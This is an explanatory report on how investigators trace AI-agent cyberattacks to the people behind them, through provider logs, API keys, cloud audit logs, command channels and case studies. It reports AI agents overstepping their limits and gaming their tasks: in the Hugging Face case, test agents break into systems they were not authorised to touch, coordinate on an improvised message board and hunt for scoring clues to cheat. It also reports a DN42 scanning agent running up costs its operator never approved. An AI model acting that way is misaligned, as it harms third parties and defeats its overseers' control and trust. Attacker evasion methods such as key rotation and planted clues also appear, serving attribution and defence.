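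The stricter setting of *k* = 9 and *m* = 6 reduces the false-match rate to 0.20%, or about 20 conversations, but it finds the agent's conversation only 79.0% of the time. A matched conversation has roughly a 4% chance of being the agent's.

A match is about 64 times as probable for the agent's conversation as for an unmarked one under the first setting (96.4% against 1.5%), and 395 times as probable under the second. These likelihood ratios make a match strong evidence under either setting, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right because the search started with 10,000 wrong conversations for every right one.

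A match therefore justifies looking at a session but not naming a customer. A quick look will often be enough to rule out false matches, since most of the 20 conversations will have nothing to do with freight companies or ransoms. The authority could also plant a new random set of properties in a later message and see which session matches again. Requiring both matches would remove most false ones, though probably not as many as multiplying the two false-match rates suggests, because a long conversation that matches one set by accident is more likely to match another.

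### Stolen keys

Even when a search finds the right account, the account holder may be a victim whose API key was stolen. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. In its complaint, Microsoft alleges that a network it calls Storm-2139 stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and let other people use them through software the network had built. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, and it describes intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. The complaint names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam.

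The users' requests went through a relay, a computer that forwards traffic for others. Microsoft's records would therefore have linked a request to the company whose key had been stolen, not to the person who typed it. But the relay kept a log of the prompts, and the network saved copies of the images on a rented Amazon server in Virginia. Investigators who obtained those records would have had a much better chance of identifying the users.

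Criminals now run entire hacking campaigns on stolen API keys. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal data-extortion group, who took a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. He or she targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with those of the keys' owners.

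An investigator can compare the suspicious requests with the account's earlier use to distinguish a thief from the account holder. If a dental software company has used its key to send appointment reminders from one IP address during office hours for a year, and requests for help with hacking then start arriving at night from another address, the new requests probably come from a different user. The company may still be able to say where it kept the key and who could have seen it.

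Account holders can also falsely claim that someone stole their key. The claim is harder to believe if the key was created the day before the attack and never used for anything else. It could still be true, because thieves who get into an account sometimes create new keys. The audit log may help show who created the key, especially if the provider also has the network address used for that sign-in.

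If an API key stolen from one company is later used in an attack on another, the same people may have carried out both crimes. The thieves may instead have sold the key. Anthropic describes brokers who trade in stolen keys, and a long gap between theft and use makes a sale more plausible.

A change of API key during an operation is poor evidence that a person stepped in. Anthropic reports that one Russian-speaking attacker's operation switched automatically to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them.

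### Resellers

Many companies buy access to a model and build it into a product, so the provider's log shows one account for all of a company's customers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an identifier that the company can attach to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI recommends hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a fixed code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI could then tell an investigator that several requests came from the same end user, but the investigator would normally have to ask the company who that was. An investigator who already had a suspect's email address might be able to hash it the same way and see whether the codes matched.

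Dishonest resellers make the records more confusing. Anthropic found that some use one stolen key after another until each runs out, so a single customer's requests could be logged under several unrelated victims' accounts. Another group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole its customers' Anthropic credentials to resell. An operator who bought this service would believe that the agent ran on Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of its requests. Anthropic might instead have records of crimes that somebody else committed with the operator's stolen credentials.

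### Models without a provider

An operator can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on private hardware. This leaves no API key to trace and no provider's log to search, so the canary protocol doesn't cover such agents. Chocron and colleagues justify this omission by arguing that even malicious operators tend to prefer hosted models because they are easier to set up and more capable.

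Operators who most want to stay hidden may avoid hosted models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-sponsored group would more naturally have built its own system than used Claude, and suspected that the hackers in the 2025 espionage case wanted to be noticed. Providers' reports cover only the operations that used their models, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers use hosted models.

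Suppose every major provider runs the strict search in the freight case and reviewers rule out all the matches. This would happen about 21% of the time if the agent had used one of those providers without rewriting its input, and every time if it had run on private hardware. The empty result is therefore about five times as probable with private hardware, but the agent could also have used a provider that refused to take part, or an operator could have rewritten the text. The result doesn't help establish whether anyone was directing the agent.

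The software that runs a private model may keep its own log of prompts and replies. The operator can delete this log at any time, but if investigators seize the machine first, they may find a longer history than a provider would have kept. The larger open-weight models need expensive chips, and an operator who doesn't own any has to rent them, which creates billing records.

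## Cloud accounts and who pays the bill

A company that rents out machines has to know whom to charge and whose orders to follow, so it keeps a billing record and an audit log. The billing record lists what the account used, what that cost, and which card or prepaid balance paid for it. The audit log lists the orders the account sent to the company's control system, such as starting a machine or creating a new user. Each entry gives the time, the network address the order came from, and the credential (a password, key or temporary pass) that authorised it.

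### What the bill and the audit log show

The freight attackers' bill might have four lines: one small server from Friday evening to Monday morning, a second from early Sunday to Monday morning, some storage, and 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic. The traffic could help confirm that the stolen customer files passed through these servers. But an invoice wouldn't show whether anyone was steering the agent.

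The audit log for the same weekend might look like this:

| Time | Order | Credential | Sent from | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 17:40 | Start a server | Password and a code from a phone | Home broadband | A person set up the operation |
| Sat 21:04 | Sign in and view the server's traffic | Password and a code from a phone | Mobile network | Somebody checked on progress |
| Sun 03:10 | Start a second server | Temporary pass belonging to the first server | The first server | Software gave the order |
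| Mon 08:15 | Delete both servers | Password and a code from a phone | Home broadband | Somebody could still stop the operation |

Saturday's entry is evidence that the programmer didn't just launch the agent and leave it, though looking at a traffic graph isn't the same as giving an order. Monday's entry is strong evidence that the operation had a principal.

Investigators can recognise entries like Sunday's in real logs. In Amazon's logs, a session name that starts with "i-" means the credential belonged to a virtual machine. Datadog Security Labs treated such a name as one sign of an intruder when a machine's credential created a new user. The name doesn't prove that no person was involved, because somebody logged in to the machine could also have used its credential.

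The audit log is also a better record of timing than the billing data. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that Amazon's log, CloudTrail, records a request to start a machine within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. By default, CloudTrail shows the past 90 days of these requests, and the customer can't edit them. CloudTrail doesn't record commands typed inside a server, so it would contain nothing about the break-in at the freight company.

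A credential in the log may also have had more than one user. Docker, a software company, points out that when Amazon's coding agent Kiro works for an engineer, it has all of that engineer's permissions and no identity of its own. An entry under the engineer's name could then record an action by either the engineer or the agent. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload a separate account and short-lived credentials, mainly to limit the damage it can do. This would also let an investigator see which orders came from the agent's credentials.

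Signs of automation are weak evidence of whether anyone was in charge. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found 25 machines whose security certificates had sequential numbers and matching timestamps, and concluded that software had set them up. Engineers have automated this kind of work for years, so the pattern is about equally likely whether or not a person was directing the operation.

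Billing records sometimes contain evidence of a person. Topping up a prepaid balance by hand, or writing to customer support to dispute a charge, suggests that somebody still cares about the account, but it doesn't show that the same person chooses the agent's targets. An automatic monthly charge requires nobody's attention, and it can continue even after the card is replaced, because card networks can pass the new number to the merchant.

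### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running the routing technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, the account JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help joining. The writer introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. The user had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's Amazon key would expire. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

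The operator had given the agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the scan needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and other equipment to keep it running if one failed. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the machines. DN42 participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have run the scan.

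The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30, and shut the agent down. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

An investigator who started with this bill would have quickly traced the card to the operator, the right person to ask about the scan because they had requested it. But the agent chose the servers, and nothing in Lan Tian's or InfoQ's account suggests that the operator approved them. One operation can therefore belong to two of the four cases. The operator launched the scan and left it to run, but never ordered the spending. The operator argued that the agent had made the mistake and that this justified a refund.

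The audit log would have shown when the agent applied the template, how often, and with which key, but not whether the operator had agreed to the plan. To learn that, an investigator would need the messages between the operator and the agent, which the model provider might still have.

DN42's records contain a hint that a person stepped in at least once. The agent told the administrators that it couldn't write code in their repository without its user's explicit permission, and they told it to ask. It later proposed a change to the repository. If the restriction was real, the operator probably gave permission in between, but the agent could also have ignored the restriction or misdescribed it.

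One participant on the network thought that the first message didn't read like an agent's work and that its talk of deadlines sounded like a scam. Amazon's log could help here, since a rapid series of near-identical orders is more likely to come from software than from a person clicking through menus.

Other people may also have added to the bill. Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent", which covers wasting the agent's outgoing traffic. Amazon charges for that traffic, so a large bill can partly reflect what strangers persuaded an agent to do.

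### When the payer is the wrong person

An agency with three staff that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month incurred a $14,000 charge in a single day. InfoQ reports that attackers had taken access keys from one of the agency's servers and run up the charge by using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that should have cost less than $100, but its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock.

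The agency's bill and the DN42 operator's would have looked similar to an investigator, because both showed sudden charges far larger than the customer expected. But the agency was the victim of a theft, while the DN42 operator had deployed the agent that spent the money. The audit logs should differ more than the bills, because a thief's orders tend to stand out from the account's earlier use, and the DN42 agent used a key its operator had given it for the job.

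Hijackers can also rent machines at the victim's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an AI-assisted intruder who found working credentials in publicly readable storage and used them to start machines with expensive AI chips. The credentials belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate routine tasks. The victim would have been billed for the machines, and the first entries in the audit log would have appeared under that automation user's name.

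There is no good estimate of how often tracing a cloud bill identifies the wrong person. Most published figures are based on known break-ins. Google, for instance, reported in 2021 that attackers had used 86% of 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud to mine cryptocurrency. That figure shows what hijackers used the machines for, but not what share of suspicious machines had been hijacked.

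The payer can mislead in several other ways:

- **Stolen cards.** The cardholder usually knows nothing about the server, but the bank's fraud file may show where the thief got the number. The host still has the sign-in addresses, which belong to the thief or to a relay.
- **Free credits.** Many cloud companies give new customers a trial allowance, so an operation can run for weeks without a payment. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported in 2023 that one group had opened more than 130,000 accounts on various platforms to mine cryptocurrency with free or unpaid computing. The group had automated the sign-ups, so the number of accounts reveals nothing about the number of people.
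- **Resellers.** A reseller buys computing in bulk and rents it out under its own name. The cloud company's bill then leads to the reseller, and only the reseller's file leads to the customer.
- **Cryptocurrency hosts.** Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and ask for nothing more than an email address. Their payment record is a blockchain transaction, which an investigator has to trace separately.

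A straw holder can pay the bills as well as open the account. If the student in the freight case had lent the programmer her card along with her passport, the billing and identity records would have matched, but both would have identified her instead of the programmer.

A payment may still be better evidence of a person at the start of an operation than a completed sign-up form. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier reproduces a message from an agent called Tenner, which had tried to open accounts on many websites and listed what stopped it. It described the websites as "Open at the identity layer, closed at the capital layer." Getting money was apparently harder for it than registering. This is one agent's report about itself, and paying would be no harder than registering for an agent that had its own money.

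### Rules for identifying cloud customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, and the US government has tried to extend a similar duty to cloud companies. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have made US providers of rented computing verify the identity of foreign customers, including the real owners behind an account.

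The Commerce Department's proposal covered proxy services, domain name resolution and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, as well as ordinary servers, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. US providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers, according to *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Akin.

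According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*, a provider that couldn't verify somebody could refuse the account, allow restricted use while it kept trying, close the account, or watch it more closely. Providers with an approved programme for deterring abuse could ask for an exemption from the identity checks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini added that Commerce could have blocked customers it thought might use the cloud for malicious cyber activity, or set conditions on their use.

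The public comment period for the Commerce Department's proposed identity checks on cloud customers closed in April 2024, but the department had not issued a final rule by February 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, also lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the later one, on AI, in January 2025. The identity checks come from the earlier one, which he signed in 2021.

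A newer rule does require some cloud companies to investigate their customers, but for a different purpose. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from BIS, the Commerce bureau that controls exports, took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting abroad the AI chips they can't freely buy. Overseas data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

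According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies only when a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A large open-weight model can run on eight or sixteen of these chips, and the freight attackers' servers needed no AI chips because the agent called a hosted model. The rule might expose the parent company behind a huge training project, but it wouldn't identify the programmer.

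### Whether identity checks would help

The 2024 proposal responds to a real problem. *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (Friedman, 2024) quotes the department's case that foreign attackers have used American cloud services for espionage, data theft and attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the 2021 order, such attackers can move to replacement servers and destroy evidence before officials finish the legal process for the first set. If the provider had already collected a verified name, that record would remain after the attacker moved. It would help most against an operator who now rents servers directly under an invented name.

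The burden of identity checks would fall largely on customers who have done nothing wrong. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have to answer too. Collections of passport scans attract thieves, and a fraudster can use a leaked scan to impersonate the customer. Journalists and dissidents have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names.

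Slack and colleagues compare the requirements to those in finance and call them potentially burdensome. Small hosts would probably find them hardest to meet, since they have fewer customers to cover the cost of compliance staff. The industry also objected to a separate duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. In i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), hosting companies asked to rely on what customers certify about their models. This would be cheaper and spare providers from inspecting customers' work, but a dishonest customer could sign a false statement.

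For investigators, the most serious objection to identity checks is displacement. An operator who can't use a false name at an American host can rent from a foreign one that takes cryptocurrency, borrow an identity, or hijack an account whose owner has already passed the check. Even a perfect check would have confirmed only the victim's name in the $14,000 case, and it wasn't needed to find the operator in the DN42 case because the card already led to them.

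Stricter identity checks would still make some attacks slower and more expensive, and an operator who has to recruit a student creates a witness. Choosing a host without such checks would also look more suspicious, just as a missing identifier would if most agents carried one. But the checks would not show whether the operator steered the agent all weekend or left it alone after Friday. An investigator would need the sign-in times and the audit log for that, and a host can keep both without verifying its customers' identities.

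## Command-and-control links

A cloud company's audit log may show that somebody signed in to the agent's server, but it doesn't record what that person told the agent to do. Instructions travel over a command-and-control link, which might be a chat app, a web page that the agent checks every few minutes, or a direct log-in to the machine. Security reports often use the term for any traffic between a victim's machine and an attacker's server, even though much of it contains no instructions.

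### Beacons, drop points and tasking channels

A beacon is a short message that software sends at intervals to report that it is still running. A drop point is where software leaves stolen data for collection. A tasking channel carries instructions to the software. One server often handles all three, so contact with it does not by itself show that somebody is in command.

*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes malware called Hades. An infected machine contacts one page on the attacker's server to check in, a second to fetch its tasks and a third to upload results.

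Suppose the freight attackers' agent installs similar malware, which checks in with the rented server every minute. These check-ins, called beacons, show that the malware works and where somebody configured it to report. They would look the same whether the programmer steered the agent all weekend, left it alone, or had died before the weekend began.

A beacon's timing can also mislead. Hades can be set to stay quiet outside working hours to avoid notice, and to stop for good on a chosen date. An investigator could mistake the daily silence for a team going home in the evening, and the permanent one for a decision to end the operation. A pattern of office hours is better evidence of people when it appears in sign-ins or typed messages.

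A drop point shows that somebody wanted the data when they set it up, but not that a person later collected it. Cisco Talos, the security research team at the networking company Cisco, tracks a Chinese-speaking criminal group as UAT-10147. The group's tools sent details of victims' machines to a public web service that records whatever is sent to a given address, and one of the group's scripts collected the results automatically. A download from the drop point to a home internet connection would be better evidence of a person.

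Of the three channels, only the tasking channel gives direct evidence that the software was being directed, because it contains the decisions about what the software should do next. If a message on Saturday evening instructs the freight agent to leave the payroll system and copy the customer files, somebody or something chose a target at that moment.

Commands to an operation's software can be hard to recognise. MITRE's *Web Service*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes the "dead drop resolver", a post on an ordinary website that contains a command server's address, often disguised. MITRE also lists one-way channels, in which software reads its commands from a popular website and sends any results elsewhere. The victim's logs might then show only visits to a well-known site. But somebody had to open the account that published the post, and the website may still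 have the sign-up details and the time of each change.

### Instructions from other programs

The sender of an instruction may itself be software. A scheduler can prompt an agent to continue every morning, and one agent can divide a job among several others.

The operator of BOSSAI, the 12-agent system, worked alone from Taiwan. According to Acronis, some of the agents built and maintained the system while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator had instructed them not to ask for attention, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. An investigator who saw only the messages reaching one attacking agent might find that none of the instructions came from a person, although a person had set up the whole system.

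An attacker can also give instructions before the attack starts. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker who combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks into a system that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The system fixed problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Investigators monitoring its connections during those hours might have seen no instructions being sent.

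To find a person, an investigator has to trace an instruction to its source. A message from a chat account is better evidence of a person if somebody signed in to that account from a phone a minute earlier. An instruction that reacts to something the software could not have learned, such as a phone call from the victim, is also good evidence. Spelling mistakes and an informal tone are much weaker evidence, since a model can produce both.

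The best record of what a person asked an AI agent to do during an operation may be on the attacker's own computer. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex log prompts on the machine where they run, and Cisco Talos has collected a large number of these logs from attackers. Trend Micro, another security company, found a command server that exposed conversations between an attacker and an AI agent. According to those conversations, the attackers compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

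In another case, Cisco Talos recovered the operator's standing instructions and settings, along with the tools and their output, but no conversation. The settings let the agent run 121 types of command without asking permission. These files are good evidence of what their author wanted, but the author could have written them well before the attack and taken no further part.

### The DeepSeek campaign run over Telegram

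On 30 July 2026, Unit 42 published an investigation of a Chinese-speaking hacker who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker used the messaging app Telegram to give orders to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that connects an AI model to a computer's command line. Hermes sent the task to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model chose the steps, and Hermes carried them out.

The settings that Unit 42 recovered show that Hermes called DeepSeek's own API directly, so DeepSeek hosted the model and its servers received the prompts. Summaries of the case disagree on this point. Telegram may hold useful records too. It normally requires a phone number to open an account, and since September 2024 its terms have allowed it to give users' phone numbers and IP addresses to authorities that make valid legal requests.

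The investigators could see the operation because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, Hermes started a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, which let anyone on the internet browse the hacker's files.

| What the server exposed | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Hermes session logs | The agent's actions and the reasons it gave for them |
| Command history | Work at the command line, including work by hand |
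| Settings for four AI tools | Which models the hacker tried, and how the requests travelled |
| API keys | Accounts that other companies can look up |
| Attack scripts and target lists | Intended victims |

The hacker had emptied some folders and deleted a list of targets, and no Codex conversations survived. In the main Hermes session, from 7 May, the investigators recovered no input from the operator after the initial task.

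During that session the agent changed its own plan. It began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations but couldn't break into any. It concluded that 84 was too few to be worth more effort, compared 10 families of products, and picked the automation tool n8n because it had a severe flaw and the published attack code for it was popular. A search found 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three that were vulnerable, but it couldn't break into those either.

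The hacker had more success working by hand. They stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and ran commands on 11 systems that used the programming tool Marimo. They also manually attacked nine web servers and three remote-access gateways, and returned to a Malaysian government body over several days, later hiding behind a proxy. An investigator who had only the agent's log would have missed every confirmed success and most of the evidence that a person was choosing targets.

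According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), the operator sent one instruction and walked away, but the evidence shows only that no later instruction survived in the recovered session. The Telegram command that led to the file server suggests the operator sent at least one more instruction at some point, unless that command was part of the original task. The operator appears to have started the 7 May session and left it to run, while a person plainly carried out the manual attacks.

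The identification relied more on a public profile than on any network trace. The hacker maintains a GitHub project called 1DayNews, which collects reports of serious software flaws from 17 sources, filters them with DeepSeek and sends alerts over Telegram. Unit 42 cites this activity to support its assessment that the hacker is based in Zhuhai, China, and attacks opportunistically. It doesn't explain how it tied the GitHub account to the exposed server, and it gives no legal name. The use of DeepSeek and Telegram on both would be a weak link by itself, because so many people use them. Investigators could next check the sign-up records at GitHub and Telegram.

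OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes is linked to the campaign. The hacker sent Codex requests through a third-party proxy service, so the account might belong to whoever runs the proxy rather than to the hacker.

### Thailand's finance ministry and UAT-10147

Investigators can recover many files without learning much about the person behind an operation. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, found three open directories on a server in Hong Kong. They held 585 files, including stolen credentials, attack code written for Thailand's Ministry of Finance, and output from a Hermes agent that was exploring the ministry's network.

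The operator had run Hermes in a mode that removes requests for human approval. A person would be expected to send fewer messages in that mode but could still give new orders. Some logs indicated that the operator had told the agent to search a folder containing office documents and personnel records. There was no evidence that any of those files had left the ministry.

The clues to the operator's identity were weak. A file recorded a log-in to the server from another address in Hong Kong. The password for the agent's control page contained a Chinese word that roughly means "Thunder God", and the operator had a key for FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines. Hunt.io concluded, with low-to-medium confidence, that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well, which is true of a very large number of people. The FOFA key is probably a better lead than the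 password, since FOFA may be able to match it to a customer.

The Thai operator and knaithe both used Hermes and FOFA, but this is poor evidence that they are connected. By July 2026, Hermes was among the most widely deployed public agent programs, with more than 140,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub.

UAT-10147 left an open directory too. It contained a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack, split into files of roughly 10,000, and an AI-written guide to one attack method. The guide included a record of a live break-in, with the names and addresses of the target's machines. AI agents also work from written playbooks, so the guide doesn't prove that a person read it.

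One script contained the path to a folder on the attacker's desktop, which included the user name "dajiba", a vulgar Chinese phrase. The malware also contained folder names that included "xshen", a nickname that had appeared in earlier research. Cisco Talos has medium confidence that some components are associated with xshen. But somebody sells this malware as a service, so the folder names may identify its developer or a previous customer instead of the person who broke into these servers. Investigators matched knaithe's public profile to the files, but they have not matched one for dajiba or the Thai operator.

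### From a server to a person

A victim's log normally contains only the last address in a chain. The programmer in the freight case could connect from a laptop to a hijacked home router, then to the rented server, and then to the freight company. The freight company would see the server's address, and the hosting company would see the router's. The router's owner would know as little about the attack as the woman in Arkansas in Lin's example.

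Relays of this kind are plentiful. One botnet, Kimwolf, has taken over more than 2 million Android devices, most of them cheap television boxes. Attackers may also share relays. Particle.news' *Cisco Talos Exposes China-Linked UAT-7290 Targeting Telcos* describes an espionage group that turns hijacked devices into relays which other groups may use, so two attacks from the same device may come from different groups. In Google's case of the six-hour credential theft, the agents' traffic came from the first victim's network addresses, so tracing it would have led to that victim.

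Home routers often keep few logs and may lose them when restarted. Investigators who reach a relay while the attacker is still using it can record the next address in the chain. Those who arrive later may have to rely on the internet provider's traffic records, if it kept any.

A server's past use can also mislead investigators. In 2025, the Hong Kong server in the Thai case had hosted a controller for ShadowPad, malware associated with Chinese state-backed groups. Hunt.io judged a security certificate from that period to be unrelated to the new activity, but still listed the server's ShadowPad history among its reasons for thinking the operator spoke Chinese. That history is weak evidence unless the same customer rented the server throughout, which the hosting company's billing record could confirm or rule out.

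The person sending commands through a server may not be its owner. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had taken over command servers belonging to Iranian hackers and used them against its own targets. Someone who traced instructions to one of those servers could have blamed Iran for commands that Turla sent.

### Planted clues

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers found features that resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. A hidden block of data about the tools used to build the program seemed an especially strong clue because it was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

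Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared that block with the rest of the program. The block described an older set of programming tools than the ones that had produced the code, so somebody had copied it from the North Korean malware. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and others. The British government said the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

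The language of code comments is easier to fake than that block of data, and AI models have made it easier still, since anyone can ask for comments in fluent Russian. Otto reports that Google attributed the automated attack system exploit_agent to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, including a note in a configuration file to enter API keys there and not in a chat. Google's researchers didn't name a group or a state, which is sensible given this kind of evidence.

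A clue is harder to dismiss as a plant if leaving it seriously harmed the operation. The files that knaithe's agent exposed included working material such as API keys and attack scripts, and publishing them ended the campaign's secrecy. Someone who wanted to frame another hacker could have planted a nickname and given up much less.

### When no instructions arrive

Suppose investigators watch the freight agent's Telegram channel for a week. The agent continues to attack companies, but no instruction arrives. If a person actively steering the agent had only a 5% chance of staying quiet that long, the silence is about 20 times as likely with nobody steering as with someone actively steering.

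The figure drops quickly if the agent might receive instructions through another channel. If 30% of operators who steer their agents would use a route that investigators aren't watching, a steered agent would appear silent about 34% of the time. Silence would then be only about three times as likely with no one steering as with someone steering. Before giving the silence much weight, investigators should check for direct log-ins to the server and for web pages that the agent reads regularly.

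A command channel with no messages doesn't help distinguish an agent that somebody launched and left from an agent without a principal. The channel would look the same whether the programmer was waiting for money to arrive or had died. Records of somebody receiving the agent's reports are more useful. If the Telegram account that gets them signs in every evening, a person is probably reading them and could step in. If it hasn't signed in for six months, this is less likely, though the programmer may have another way to check on the agent.

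Contact with victims can also reveal someone who still has an interest in the operation. Unit 42 describes an attacker who said during negotiations that they had used advanced AI models and agent software designed for attacks. An agent could negotiate too, so investigators would still want to know who signed in to the account that sent the replies.

Investigators can sometimes learn more by interrupting the operation. If the hosting company suspends the freight agent's server and somebody writes from a phone to ask why, a person is still looking after it. A replacement server that starts within seconds is weaker evidence, because software can start one automatically. If nothing happens, the programmer may be dead, or may have decided the server wasn't worth the risk of getting caught.

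## When the trail leads to an organisation that did not order the conduct

Suppose that in the freight case a well-known software company had rented the server and paid with its own card. The calls to the model used the company's API key, and its engineers signed in on Friday. An investigator could confirm all of this within a few days. But the engineers say they gave the agent a test to pass, and that nobody asked it to break into a freight company.

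If they are right, someone ran the operation but did not order the break-in. The account records can't help decide this, because they would show the same company, card and key if the engineers had ordered it. Most of the evidence that could settle the question is inside the company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much a victim can learn without finding out who attacked it. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events. It knew how the intruders had got in and which credentials they had taken, and it concluded that a system of AI agents had run the whole campaign. It didn't know which model the agents used, or whether a provider hosted it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

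Some of the trail led to the wrong people. The agents had worked partly from a machine they had also broken into, which somebody else was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July about the third parties involved. An unknown party had set up the software on that machine and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a public cybersecurity test. An investigator who trusted the label might have started by looking into the researchers who maintain the test.

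OpenAI had much better records but didn't know that they concerned Hugging Face. It was running ExploitGym, a similar test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Its technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure give this sequence:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents take over servers until the company shuts them out | The test is running, and nobody notices the attack |
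| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, attacker unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to unexpected behaviour in a test run |
| 20 July | Recognises two of the credentials that OpenAI has found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account the agents used |
| 21 July | | Says publicly that its models were responsible |

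It took nine days from the first server takeover to connect the two investigations. OpenAI's question on 17 July shows that an operator can contact a victim without realising that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI lists three matches from 20 July. The credentials were the weakest match because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of an internal OpenAI server. Few outsiders would have had reason to use that server. But a criminal who had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there would probably have produced all three matches, so investigators still needed the agents' own logs.

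### What OpenAI's internal records showed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days there. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

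In the task prompts, OpenAI told each agent to exploit one target through one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The prompts contained no instruction to attack Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning fits these prompts. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. If somebody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, at least some agents would probably have mentioned the order.

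Many agents received orders from other agents. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. An investigator with only one transcript could have seen an instruction to help with the attack and looked for a person who had sent it.

The agents' motive also makes an order from OpenAI less likely. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program. OpenAI had little to gain from this, because cheating would spoil the results of its own test. But the agents also downloaded four private code repositories, so it would be worth checking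 whether any OpenAI employee later opened them.

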